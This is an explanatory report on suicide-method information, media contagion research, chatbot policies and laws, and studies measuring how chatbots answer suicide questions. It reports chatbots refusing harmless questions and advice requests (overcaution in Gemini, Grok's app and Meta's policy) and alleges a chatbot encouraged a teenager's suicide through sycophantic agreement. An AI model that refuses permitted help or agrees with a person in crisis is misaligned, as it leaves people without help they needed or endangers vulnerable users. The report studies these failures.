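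Even in Taiwan, knowing about the method was not enough to make people use it. By 2006–08 it was the most common suicide method among people aged 25 to 44 in 21 of 22 cities and counties, while most people over 45 who died by suicide used older methods. Older people could buy the same products and read the same newspapers. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how acceptable each age group found the method. They found a similar pattern in farming counties, where all age groups had access to pesticides but mainly elderly people used them for suicide.

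Restricting physical access was one of the responses that worked after the method became widely known. In a community trial in New Taipei City, shops made a product used in the method slower to buy, and customers had to ask staff for it. Deaths by the method fell, and deaths by other methods did not increase. The researchers suggest that the wait may have deterred people acting on impulse. Customers also had to speak to someone, unlike people reading a web page.

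### What news reports change

Studies of celebrity suicides support the same conclusion. The meta-analysis *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) found that suicides rose by 13% after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. The meta-analysis covered 31 studies with data from 1947 to 2016, according to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*. Because total suicides rose too, the reports probably did more than change the method used by people who would have died anyway.

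It is hard to tell what in the reports caused the rise. Readers learn how someone died, but they also learn that a person they admired chose to die, and they may identify with that person. The rise in suicides by the same method is good evidence that mentioning a method matters. It doesn't separate the effect of the mention from the effect of technical detail, and readers already knew most of the methods in the news.

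Cheng and colleagues tested this distinction, in effect, by comparing the new method in Hong Kong with familiar ones. They matched 6,958 suicides between 1998 and 2005 with 6,308 newspaper articles, allowing for divorce, unemployment and property prices. On average, each article about a suicide by the new method preceded 0.56 additional suicides by that method, while each article about a suicide by any other method preceded 0.50 additional suicides by other methods. The effect lasted only a day or two. Readers already knew about the familiar methods, so those articles seem to have worked by reminding them of suicide and its methods.

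The size of these effects is hard to believe. Taken literally, they would mean that newspaper articles caused nearly half of the city's suicides in those years. In the model, suicides also did not lead to more articles about suicide, which is odd because the articles were reports of suicides. About a fifth of the deaths had no exact date, so the researchers had to assign one. The model probably sometimes counted the death that an article reported as a death that followed the article. The match between the method in the news and the method used is more credible than the size of the effects.

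Reporting guidelines are meant to apply these findings. Thomas and colleagues cite Vienna, where suicides on the underground railway fell by 80% after the introduction of guidelines for journalists. Guidelines of this kind also discourage prominent and dramatic coverage, so leaving out method details can't explain the whole fall. The content of a report can also help. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on media influence and violence, summarises earlier research in which reports describing a method were associated with increases in suicide, and reports of people coping with a crisis with decreases.

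### People who looked for methods online

News coverage reaches people who were not looking for it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a method is more like someone who searches for one online.

Rodway and colleagues examined official investigations, mostly inquests, into the suicides of 544 people aged 10 to 19 between 2014 and 2016. Sixty-eight of them (13%) had searched online for information about methods. Twenty-one died by a method they had searched for and 12 by a different one. For the other 35, the records did not say which method they had looked up.

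These numbers put a rough limit on what withholding information could have achieved. Even if blocking each of those searches would have saved a life, the other 87% of deaths would still have happened. The true share who searched is probably higher, because many investigations did not mention the young person's devices. But it is far too generous to assume that blocking every search would have saved a life. About half of the 21 used the method that was already the most common among young people, and Rodway and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a search informed that choice. They also cite an older study of coroners' records in which the internet had contributed to only 2% of suicides among people over 25.

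Interviews with survivors show how such searches happen. For *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes*, Biddle, Derges and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 young adults from a long-running population study and 20 hospital patients who had harmed themselves. All 33 had used the internet in connection with suicide or self-harm, so the interviews can't show how common such use is.

Most of the young adults were ambivalent. They typed in how they felt, looked for people in the same position, followed links and came across methods on the way. Some had set out to find help, but the lower their mood, the further they moved from looking for it. For people like this, a chatbot that does not volunteer methods removes a hazard, and one that also keeps talking with them about what brought them there may protect them more.

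About three quarters of the hospital patients searched with a purpose. Nearly all looked up methods they already knew of or had thought of themselves, and they checked one source against another. Much of what they read was ordinary factual material written for readers with no interest in suicide. Many had survived an earlier attempt and wanted to make sure they would not survive the next. *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, based on interviews with British clinicians, reports the same motive. It also reports that researching methods was the most common suicide-related internet use that patients disclosed.

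A refusal from one source would not have stopped these patients. But Biddle and colleagues found many cases in which the information had shaped a later attempt. It also put some people off, when they learned that a method was riskier or more unpleasant than they had thought.

Two people in the study reacted differently to web pages that promised a list of methods but instead asked the reader not to go through with suicide. A young adult thought the message was kind, put the phone down and went to sleep. A hospital patient was annoyed and wanted facts. These pages did roughly what a chatbot does when it declines a request for methods and responds to the distress behind it. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the wider pattern in the interviews, in which patients became less willing to accept help as their intent grew stronger. The same person could become more or less willing over time.

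### Knowing about a method and using it

If knowledge largely determined which method people used, they would mostly use the methods they had thought about. Marzano, Katsampa and colleagues (2021), in *Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, surveyed 1,398 people in the United Kingdom who had thought about suicide, 712 of whom had attempted it. More than nine in ten had considered a specific method, and most had considered several. Among those who had attempted suicide, most who had considered a less common method had never used it. The most common kind of method was an exception, since fewer than one in ten of those who had considered it reported using a different one.

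People also gave different reasons for considering a method than for using one. Of the 712 who had made an attempt, 25% mentioned accessibility as a reason for having considered a method, and 44% as a reason for using one. A method's perceived effectiveness mattered less when people made an attempt than when they were thinking about it. Marzano and colleagues conclude that cognitive availability matters more when people are thinking about suicide, and physical availability when they attempt it. This supports restricting physical access to methods more than withholding information about them.

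The respondents were volunteers, mostly women, recalling what they had thought at the time, sometimes long afterwards. Like all studies of survivors, the study could not include people who died. About 10% of respondents said they had used a method after being exposed to it through family, friends or the media, so outside information played a part for some.

Some of the survey's smaller numbers support refusal better than its main result does. In answers to open-ended questions about methods, 58 people said they had decided against one because they feared surviving, possibly with injuries, and 51 because they feared not getting it right. A confident, detailed answer could have removed the uncertainty that stopped them. But nine people had dropped a method after researching it, so information can also create doubts. The survey did not ask everyone about deterrents, so these counts can't show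 which effect is more common.

Interviews by Jones and colleagues seem at first to contradict the theory that technical knowledge brings a person closer to a method, and the researchers point out this conflict. They spoke to 20 adults who had been preoccupied by the suicide of someone close to them. Nine talked about which method they might consider, and all nine felt an aversion to the one used by the person they had lost. Some thought it would be too painful or distressing, and four did not want anyone to find them as they or others had found that person.

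These nine people had learned about the method through a death, and they knew the damage it did to a family. A chatbot's written answer would include none of that. The interviews are better evidence that people can come to see suicide as an option while rejecting a particular method. Twelve of the 20 said suicide had come to seem more of an option for them since the death, and some who rejected the method they knew had thought about others. Putting someone off one method therefore doesn't necessarily make them safer.

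### How a fact differs from a barrier

A ban on a pesticide works because the product eventually runs out. A chatbot's refusal to explain a method does not use up the supply of information, because other copies of the explanation remain available and anyone who has one can make more. A study of information accessibility in mainland China found that social media had brought the new East Asian method into the country and that people could easily find information about it there.

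This makes refusal by a single company more like the weaker kinds of physical restriction, such as licensing a pesticide instead of banning it. Even if every chatbot refused, people could still get the information from search engines, books and other people. Removing all the factual material that Biddle's patients used would also take it away from those who need it for other reasons, including parents who want to know what to lock up.

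Much of the relevant knowledge is also common, as it was among the families and farmers whom the gas and pesticide measures protected. When a chatbot refuses to answer a question about a method that most adults have heard of, it may withhold little that the person doesn't already know.

People also keep what they learn about a method through every later crisis. This weakens the comparison with barriers, because refusing today does nothing about what someone already knows. But it is also a reason to be careful, because nobody can take an answer back, and one given during a mild crisis could matter in a severe one years later.

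### What a chatbot adds to a search page

The best reply to these objections is that a chatbot can do more than a web page, which shows everyone the same text. It can fit its answer to what a person has said about their circumstances, correct a mistake in their plan, answer their next question and encourage them. The objection that the information is available elsewhere applies to separate facts, but much less to help with putting them together.

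Biddle's patients had to compare sources themselves, look up things they already had at home and try to judge which accounts to trust. This took time, and on the way they came across things that could weaken their resolve. Some avoided personal stories because these made suicide feel too real, and many had to look past offers of help. A direct answer from a chatbot would have spared them all of this, so a refusal at least keeps those obstacles in place.

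Before chatbots existed, one patient found something close to a tailored source in online chatrooms, where other users answered her technical questions and urged her on. "You are looking for people to agree with you", she told the interviewers. Her suicidal thoughts were more persistent than those of the other participants, and her attempts were more dangerous, so she may have sought out the chatrooms because she was already at greater risk. Still, she described receiving both advice and approval, and a chatbot could supply both at any hour. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should question or disagree with them, makes this more likely.

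Refusal may also help by causing delay. If Whiteside is right that the most intense feelings can pass within hours, a person does not have to go without the information for long. The trial in New Taipei City suggests that even a small obstacle can matter, but that obstacle limited access to something people needed for the act. Someone refused by a chatbot may find the information with another search, or may already have everything they need. A few minutes' delay is more likely to help if the chatbot uses the time to keep the person talking or to bring someone else in.

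The news studies count deaths after publication, the inquests record what people had searched for, and the interviews and surveys rely on people's memories. None of them followed people after a chatbot refused them, or compared them with people who received an answer. Any estimate of how many attempts refusals prevent, including zero, would therefore be a guess.

### Which information could refusal matter for?

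The case for withholding information is strongest for methods that people do not already know. The East Asian evidence shows that an unfamiliar method can spread quickly without any growth in physical supply, and there are signs that this spread added deaths in some places. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could mention a rare method in many separate conversations, and the combined effect might be closer to that of a newspaper than to private advice. A chatbot that does not introduce methods can protect people who never asked about them.

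Refusal could also matter when someone asks for details that would settle their doubts about whether a method will work, or for advice fitted to what they have within reach. Such information might lead them to make an attempt they would have put off, or make an attempt more likely to kill them. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from people's own accounts of why they hesitated or what they searched for. But a person in crisis loses little by not getting these details, so even a small chance of preventing a death would justify withholding them.

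Refusing to acknowledge that a well-known method exists, or withholding general facts that appear in ordinary safety advice, has much less benefit. It can also prevent a useful conversation. Marzano and colleagues suggest that clinicians who explore why a person favours a method can challenge false beliefs about it and find signs of ambivalence. They also warn that correcting such beliefs carries risks, since a person who gives up one method may turn to another. A chatbot can ask what draws someone to a method, and whether they can put it out of reach, without explaining how it works.

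A chatbot could withhold every technical detail about a method and still approve of a person's decision to die, for example by telling them that their family would be better off without them. The patient in the chatrooms wanted that kind of approval, and a rule against giving method information would not have kept it from her.

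## What do company policies and laws ask chatbots to do?

OpenAI forbids its chatbots to give the advice or encouragement that this patient found in the chatrooms. It also has rules about how a chatbot should speak to someone in distress, when it should suggest a crisis line and whether it may end the conversation. Refusal seems to have been nearly all of the company's written policy in 2022, but it is now a small part.

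### OpenAI's rules since 2022

OpenAI's guidelines for training ChatGPT date from July 2022, four months before its release. The chatbot was supposed to decline requests for inappropriate content, such as material that promotes hate or glorifies violence, Fortune (2023) reported when the company published the guidelines. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the instruction for self-harm was "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'".

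Accounts differ on how much this instruction covered. Ostrovsky describes a rule to refuse all conversations about self-harm, in a report on a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* describes a narrower rule, against prompts that promote, encourage or depict acts of self-harm. Under the narrower rule, the chatbot may not have had to refuse someone who only wrote that he wanted to die. The difference matters for the lawsuit because the family's lawyers argue that OpenAI replaced a strict rule with a weaker one.

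In May 2024, OpenAI published the first Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It included a rule that neither users nor outside developers could override: "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm." By default, which they could override, the chatbot was to respond to conversations about mental health by letting users feel heard, encouraging them to seek support and offering crisis resources where they applied. It "should not change or quit the conversation".

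The same document told the chatbot to keep refusals in general to one sentence. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone asking about methods, the chatbot apologises, declines and begins a crisis referral.

In February 2025, OpenAI changed "should not" to "should never" in the clause about leaving the conversation. It also expanded the rule against enabling self-harm, requiring the chatbot to tell users that they were not alone and to always advise people in imminent danger to seek immediate help. This made part of crisis referral compulsory, where before it had been only a default. The example reply to a request for methods became longer and warmer, and ended with an offer to listen.

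In the October 2025 version, OpenAI extended the rule to users who seem to be at risk "even if suicidal or self-injurious intent is not stated explicitly". In one new example, a user mentions a serious personal setback and asks where to buy an ordinary item that could be used in an attempt. The approved reply expresses concern and suggests a crisis line, without saying where to buy the item. Withholding that information achieves little because many shops sell the item, but the reply is better because it responds to what the question might mean.

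The October version also forbids the chatbot from having any relationship with the user that weakens their wish or ability to be close to other people. If a user talks about giving up on friends, for example, the chatbot should not agree that people always disappoint. OpenAI says the update only made some longstanding goals more explicit.

| What the rule governs | What OpenAI asks of the chatbot | In the Model Spec since | Can a developer override it? |
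|---|---|---|---|
| Method information | Never enable self-harm | May 2024 | No |
| Encouragement | Never encourage self-harm | May 2024 | No |
| Tone | Acknowledge feelings, without judgement or unrealistic reassurance | May 2024, in more detail from February 2025 | Yes |
| Crisis referral | Advise anyone in imminent danger to seek immediate help | May 2024 as a default, February 2025 as a fixed rule | No |
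| Continuing the conversation | Never change the subject or leave | May 2024 | Yes |
| Contact with other people | Never undermine the user's relationships | October 2025 | No |

Only the first row is about withholding information, but the last column shows that some of the other rules are weaker. Under the Model Spec, a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models can tell the chatbot to end every conversation about suicide, but it can't tell the chatbot to explain a method.

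In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the chatbot should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support offline. It should also take extra care with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If OpenAI can't tell how old a user is, it plans to treat them as a teenager until they prove otherwise.

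### What the rules leave out

In OpenAI's examples, a crisis referral alone is not enough. For a user who says he might kill himself, the company marks three replies as wrong. In one, the chatbot says it is not a therapist and gives a crisis number. In another, it tells him to be positive, and in the third, it says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject.

The approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests that the user talk to someone he trusts and gives two crisis contacts, but it contains no questions. The mental health clause tells the chatbot to explore what the user is experiencing, which could include asking questions. But neither that clause nor the one on self-harm tells it to ask whether he intends to act, who is with him or whether he has a method within reach, so a chatbot could follow both and never learn that he has a lethal method nearby. Neither clause mentions putting distance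 between the person and the method, despite the evidence for doing so.

Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raine family, told Ostrovsky that OpenAI had given the chatbot contradictory rules, to keep the conversation going but not to enable or encourage self-harm. The rules do not contradict each other as written, since a crisis counsellor tries to follow both on every call, but they could conflict in practice. A model might learn that the easiest way to keep a distressed person talking is to agree with him, which can end up encouraging self-harm.

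The lawyers also point to a list of disallowed content that OpenAI introduced in February 2025, which did not include self-harm. However, OpenAI's written policy on self-harm became stricter that month, because the version of the policy that introduced the list kept the ban on enabling self-harm as a rule that nobody could override, and added duties to it.

OpenAI's written policy is also an uncertain guide to how its models behaved. In May 2024, the company said it had not yet used the Model Spec in that form for training, although parts of it came from documents it had used. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and acknowledges that training can fall short of it or accidentally teach something else.

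### Safe completion

Older safety training taught models to either answer or refuse each request, which required them to guess why the user was asking. If a model guessed wrong, it either gave a complete harmful answer or refused someone with a good reason to ask.

Safe completion means withholding the harmful part of an answer while helping with the rest. OpenAI describes how it trains models to do this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The model first learns to reason about the company's written policies before it answers. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, which scores each answer it writes. Unsafe answers lose points in proportion to how serious the harm could be. Safe answers gain points for helping the user directly or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer alternative.

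OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained this way, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, its mistakes were less severe, and it was much more helpful. Human and automated graders both preferred its approach.

Questions about suicide methods differ from most dangerous questions because the person who might misuse the answer is also the one it would hurt. A student who gets a partial answer about a dangerous chemical only misses some detail, but a man in crisis who gets a partial answer about a method may also need something he did not ask for, such as a reason to wait until morning. Whether a model learns to offer this depends on how the scoring in training rewards indirect help. If someone only discloses suicidal thoughts, the answer has no harmful part to withhold, so the idea of safe completion gives the model little guidance.

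OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company applies safe completion to requests that look harmless on their own. A question about an everyday product can become a request for method information if the user mentioned suicide earlier. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to notice this and refuse. In rare cases, it also gives ChatGPT short notes about earlier conversations.

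Other safeguards work outside the model. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, separate software checks ChatGPT's replies and blocks those that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors and logged-out users. ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions. That may be good advice for someone who is neglecting friends, but a person in crisis could take it as a dismissal, which the rule against leaving the conversation is meant to prevent.

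### Telling someone else

Most of these rules depend on the user to contact other people. Trusted Contact, an optional feature that OpenAI began to introduce in May 2026, can contact someone for them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

- An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept.
- If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
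- A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its goal.
- If the reviewers are seriously concerned, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. The message explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way and links to advice on how to talk about it, but includes nothing the user wrote.

If the man whose marriage had ended had chosen his sister months earlier as the person to alert, she might call him that evening even if he could not bring himself to call her. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts, although those alerts have failed before.

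The feature protects only people who set it up in advance, and someone who feels like a burden may be unwilling to name anyone. An hour may be too long for a person who acts on impulse. Warning the user respects their privacy and gives them a chance to speak to their contact first, but some people may stop being open with the chatbot once they know that someone else could hear of it. OpenAI's announcement came at launch, so it has no evidence on whether the alerts prevent attempts.

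### Other companies

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a policy similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it trains Claude to respond with compassion and direct people towards human support. Separate software scans conversations on its website for signs of risk and, if it detects any, displays a panel with local helplines. Anthropic's published principles require Claude to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever instructions another company has given it. Some Claude models can end a conversation with an abusive user, but Anthropic tells them not to if the user may be in immediate danger of self-harm.

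Google's guidelines for its Gemini app deal mainly with content, and list instructions for suicide and self-harm among the things Gemini should not produce. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy instead barred people from using its products to seriously harm human life, including their own. A rule like this lets a company close an account, but gives its chatbot no guidance on how to answer someone in distress.

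Meta went furthest towards refusing to engage. In August 2025, it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. This rule covers disclosures as well as requests for method information. Under OpenAI's rules, chosen within a few months of Meta's, responding this way would be a mistake because the chatbot would have left the conversation.

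### What the law requires

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The law exempts some bots, such as those that only handle customer service.

Under SB 243, a company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must show a notice referring them to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

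From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 regulates content and referral but, apart from the reminders to minors, does little to regulate how a conversation proceeds. A chatbot could comply by showing a crisis number and then ignoring what the user said, without asking, for example, who is at home. The annual count has the same weakness because it records how many notices appeared but not whether anyone called.

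The phrase about content is also vague. It clearly covers method information and encouragement, but a cautious company might decide that it covers sympathetic discussion of suicidal thoughts and block that too.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, mainly requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users of all ages, at least every three hours of continued use, that they are not talking to a person. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and limit harm to children from companion chatbots. The inquiry set no rules for what a chatbot should do.

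The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to protect children from content that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, but the regulator, Ofcom, said in 2025 that it also covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other. A chatbot that does neither could fall outside those duties.

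The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the course of a conversation. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, to distort their behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that deliberately exploited a teenager's loneliness might break this rule even if it never mentioned a suicide method. But the ban does not require chatbots to help users, and responding clumsily or agreeing too much might not count as manipulation, even when the conversation goes badly as a result.

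### The dispute over liability

Supporters of liability point out that companies write their own rules. OpenAI replaced its 2022 instruction and revised the replacement several times without needing outside approval. Edelson accuses the company of relaxing its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement", and of testing GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, for one week instead of months to beat Google. OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment. If the accusation is true, the company gained from a risk to its users, and damages would make it bear part of the loss. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records, which bereaved families have few other ways to see.

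Some people who work in suicide prevention doubt that chatbots can do this job. Shelby Rowe, an expert quoted by eWeek, said that AI lacks the understanding to recognise psychological distress and respond to it appropriately. If she is right, companies can foresee that their chatbots will sometimes fail people in crisis, which is a good reason to hold the companies responsible for those failures. California law lets injured people sue, so they do not have to rely on a state agency to act.

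Legal pressure may already have improved products. The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company announced parental controls the next month. By May 2026, it was alerting adult users' trusted contacts. OpenAI might have done some of this anyway, but companies facing lawsuits have a strong reason not to delay.

Opponents worry that the same pressure will make chatbots withdraw from people in distress. Kaveladze and colleagues argued in March 2026 that fear of liability produces avoidance. Their argument is plausible. If a person dies after a long conversation with a chatbot, the family can search the record for a reply that did harm, but they have little to show a court if the chatbot gave a phone number and stopped. Nobody sues a company for preventing a conversation that would have helped. A company's lawyers could therefore recommend saying as little as possible, even if saying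 more would save lives.

One of the Raine family's demands shows how this could happen. Their lawsuit says ChatGPT should automatically end conversations in which suicide or self-harm methods come up, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). That would cut people off just as they were choosing a method, when they may most need someone to keep talking to them. The demand is understandable, because the family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life, and ending a conversation is better than continuing a harmful one. Transferring the user to a trained person would stop the harmful conversation without leaving the user alone.

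The companies' behaviour so far supports both sides. Meta responded to public criticism by telling its chatbots to avoid discussing suicide with teenagers. Two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI kept its rule against leaving the conversation and widened the range of messages that should prompt a supportive reply. So liability does not have to make companies avoid the subject, although two companies are too few to show what most will do.

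Kaveladze and colleagues propose modeling chatbots on community helpers, the people others turn to when they are in trouble. Gatekeeper training prepares laypeople for much the same role by teaching them to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. A chatbot designed this way would ask the direct questions that OpenAI's rules leave out. It would not have to act as a therapist, and courts could compare it with a careful layperson. But unlike a chatbot, a teacher or a priest can sit with someone until help arrives, and often knows the family.

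How companies design their chatbots depends partly on what they would be liable for. Ostrovsky writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described suicides among ChatGPT users as lives the chatbot failed to save, not as deaths it was responsible for. If courts made companies pay for every death a chatbot failed to prevent, companies could most reliably reduce the cost by having fewer conversations with people at risk. If companies instead had to pay when a chatbot gave method information, encouraged a plan or talked someone out of telling their family, they could reduce the cost by improving its conversations. Courts could also treat abandoning a user in obvious danger as negligence, so that a company would gain nothing by having its chatbot give a phone number and stop responding.

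## How reliably do chatbots withhold method information?

Researchers test how reliably chatbots withhold method information by asking them about suicide and counting how often they answer. Chatbots refuse the most explicit requests almost every time, but they differ widely on less explicit ones. One company's app can answer a question 98 times out of 100 while another company's app never answers it.

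### Thirty questions, a hundred times each

Most of the comparable figures come from a test designed by Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues. They published the first results in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025). For the test, they wrote 30 questions in consultation with psychiatrists and psychologists. Some ask about statistics or policy, some ask about methods, and some ask for advice on suicidal thoughts. Thirteen clinicians then rated from one to five how much harm a direct answer to each question could do. Six questions ended up at the top level (very high risk) and four at the bottom.

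In October 2024 the researchers put every question 100 times to three models, one from each of the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question once and refuse it the next time. Repeating the question shows how often each happens. The researchers sorted the 9,000 answers into direct and indirect. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* explains that a direct answer gave the information the question asked for, while an indirect one declined to give it.

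None of the three models directly answered any of the very-high-risk questions, which McBain called "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between these extremes, the clinicians' risk ratings had little effect on whether the models answered directly. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer were not significantly different for low-, medium- or high-risk questions than for very-low-risk ones.

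Gemini made the opposite mistake, often withholding even basic statistics. Its odds of answering directly were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. In AP's *Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response* (2025), McBain suggested that Google might have "gone overboard".

These results are out of date, because the companies have replaced all three models several times. The test collected 9,000 answers to 30 questions, which shows how consistently the models handled those questions but gives little evidence of how they would handle others. Later versions of the test have the same limit.

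### The same questions in 2026

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team that again included McBain, repeated the test in March 2026 in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They used newer versions of the three models and added xAI's Grok and Meta's Llama. They put each question to the models through both the public apps and the direct access that AI companies sell to firms building their own products, and collected 30,000 answers. The figures below for single apps, and some of the averages, are calculated from the study's question-by-question results.

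| Clinicians' rating | Number of questions | Direct answers, average of five apps | Lowest and highest app | Direct answers through developer access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 99% | 97% to 100% | 100% |
| Low | 5 | 98% | 91% to 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 10 | 71% | 48% to 89% | 87% |
| High | 5 | 48% | 18% to 85% | 80% |
| Very high | 6 | 5% | 0% to 14% | 25% |

The apps now follow the clinicians' ratings much better than the 2024 models did, at least on average. But the 5% at the bottom of the table depends too heavily on the choice of questions to be a general failure rate. One of the six very-high-risk questions accounted for 125 of the 138 direct answers. Three others, the most explicit requests in the set, together got three direct answers in 3,000 attempts across the apps and developer access. With a slightly different set of six questions, the apps' rate could have been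 close to zero or much higher than 5%.

One app answered questions at the high level 18% of the time, and another answered them 85% of the time. Most apps were fairly consistent on any single question, so chance does not explain the gap. Companies have evidently made different decisions about these questions.

The developer access figures in the last column also matter for ordinary users. Someone who confides in a video game character or a homework tool may be talking to one of these models without the safeguards of its maker's own app. Cantor and colleagues gave the models no added instructions, and they expect most products built this way to fall between the app figures and the developer figures.

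Developer access also allows a rough comparison with 2024, because McBain's team reached the models through similar cloud services. The newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini directly answered about a fifth of the very-high-risk questions through this route, while the earlier versions had answered none. The newer versions had also almost stopped refusing low-risk questions. The models seem to have become more likely to answer overall, and the companies now rely more on their apps to block dangerous answers. However, the two studies used different models and scored the answers differently, so the comparison may exaggerate the change.

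An app's safeguards can also block helpful advice. The Grok app never directly answered two requests for advice about suicidal thoughts, and it directly answered a question about where to find support online only about half the time. Through developer access, the same model answered all three every time. So the model could give the advice, but something in the app stopped it. This problem also affects people who disclose how they feel without asking about methods.

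### Refusing harmless facts

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the same 30 questions to seven models through developer access. One was Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and four of the six researchers work for the company that makes it. Their results on the most dangerous questions resemble the others. Six models answered directly less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, almost entirely because of a single question.

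The chatbots differed most on the very-low-risk questions, which ask for public statistics and the effects of a law, information available on a government website. All three versions of GPT-5 answered every one, but Kimi K2 answered 63% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 53%, DeepSeek V3 36% and Ash 5%.

Ash may have scored low without turning people away, because Stamatis and colleagues counted a reply as indirect if it acknowledged the question and asked what had prompted it, without giving the figure. A person in danger might welcome such a reply, but a student would have to ask again. The researchers acknowledge that the score could reflect sensible caution or "indiscriminate avoidance", and that they can't tell which without clinicians judging the replies. Ash did give direct answers about nine times in ten to the two requests for advice that the Grok app always deflected.

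The two 2026 studies also got conflicting results. Both tested Gemini 3 Flash through developer access, but Stamatis and colleagues recorded direct answers 22% of the time and Cantor and colleagues 71%. For one question asking for a harmless statistic, the figures were 4% and 100%. Both teams used a language model to score the answers, but with different instructions, and Google may have changed the model between the tests. Cantor and colleagues checked 300 of their scores against human judgement and found 96% agreement, which supports their scoring but doesn't explain the gap. Because the gap is so large, it would be premature to rank companies based on either study.

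### Models from the second half of 2026

No outside team appears to have repeated the 30-question test on the newest models, so the figures for them come from the companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that 99.3% of the model's replies to risky messages about suicide and self-harm through developer access did not assist the harm, compared with 100% in the Claude app. The model refused none of the harmless questions on the subject through developer access and 0.45% of them in the app. Claude Opus 5, from July, scored almost the same.

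This is a better measure than directness because it reflects whether the reply would have helped someone do harm. But it is less independent, since Anthropic wrote the messages, graded the replies and sells the model. The scores also cover single messages. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in only 60% of test conversations that ran over several exchanges without the app's instructions.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest models at the time were in some respects worse than earlier ones at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions in its app, which again left developer access less protected.

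OpenAI has published less on this subject. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones, but gives no separate figures for suicide. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* reports that an October 2025 update raised GPT-5's score on requests for self-harm instructions from 0.805 to 0.890 out of 1. OpenAI chose hard cases for that test, so the score does not show how often the model fails on ordinary requests.

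The chatbot versions tested in outside studies are usually out of date by the time the studies are published. In their systematic review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) identify this rapid turnover as a limitation of the whole field. They also call for research on how the replies affect the people who receive them, which none of these tests measured.

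### What "answered directly" leaves out

Cantor and colleagues call directness a "coarse safety proxy", and their own examples show why. A reply that urges a person with suicidal thoughts to call a crisis line counts as direct, because the person had asked for advice, while a reply that says it can't help and then gives a crisis contact counts as indirect. Both replies offer much the same help, yet by the usual reading the second is safer. Another reply counts as direct although it only sends the user to a licensed doctor. One of the indirect replies came from a chatbot that had searched for the answer and failed to find it, rather than refusing.

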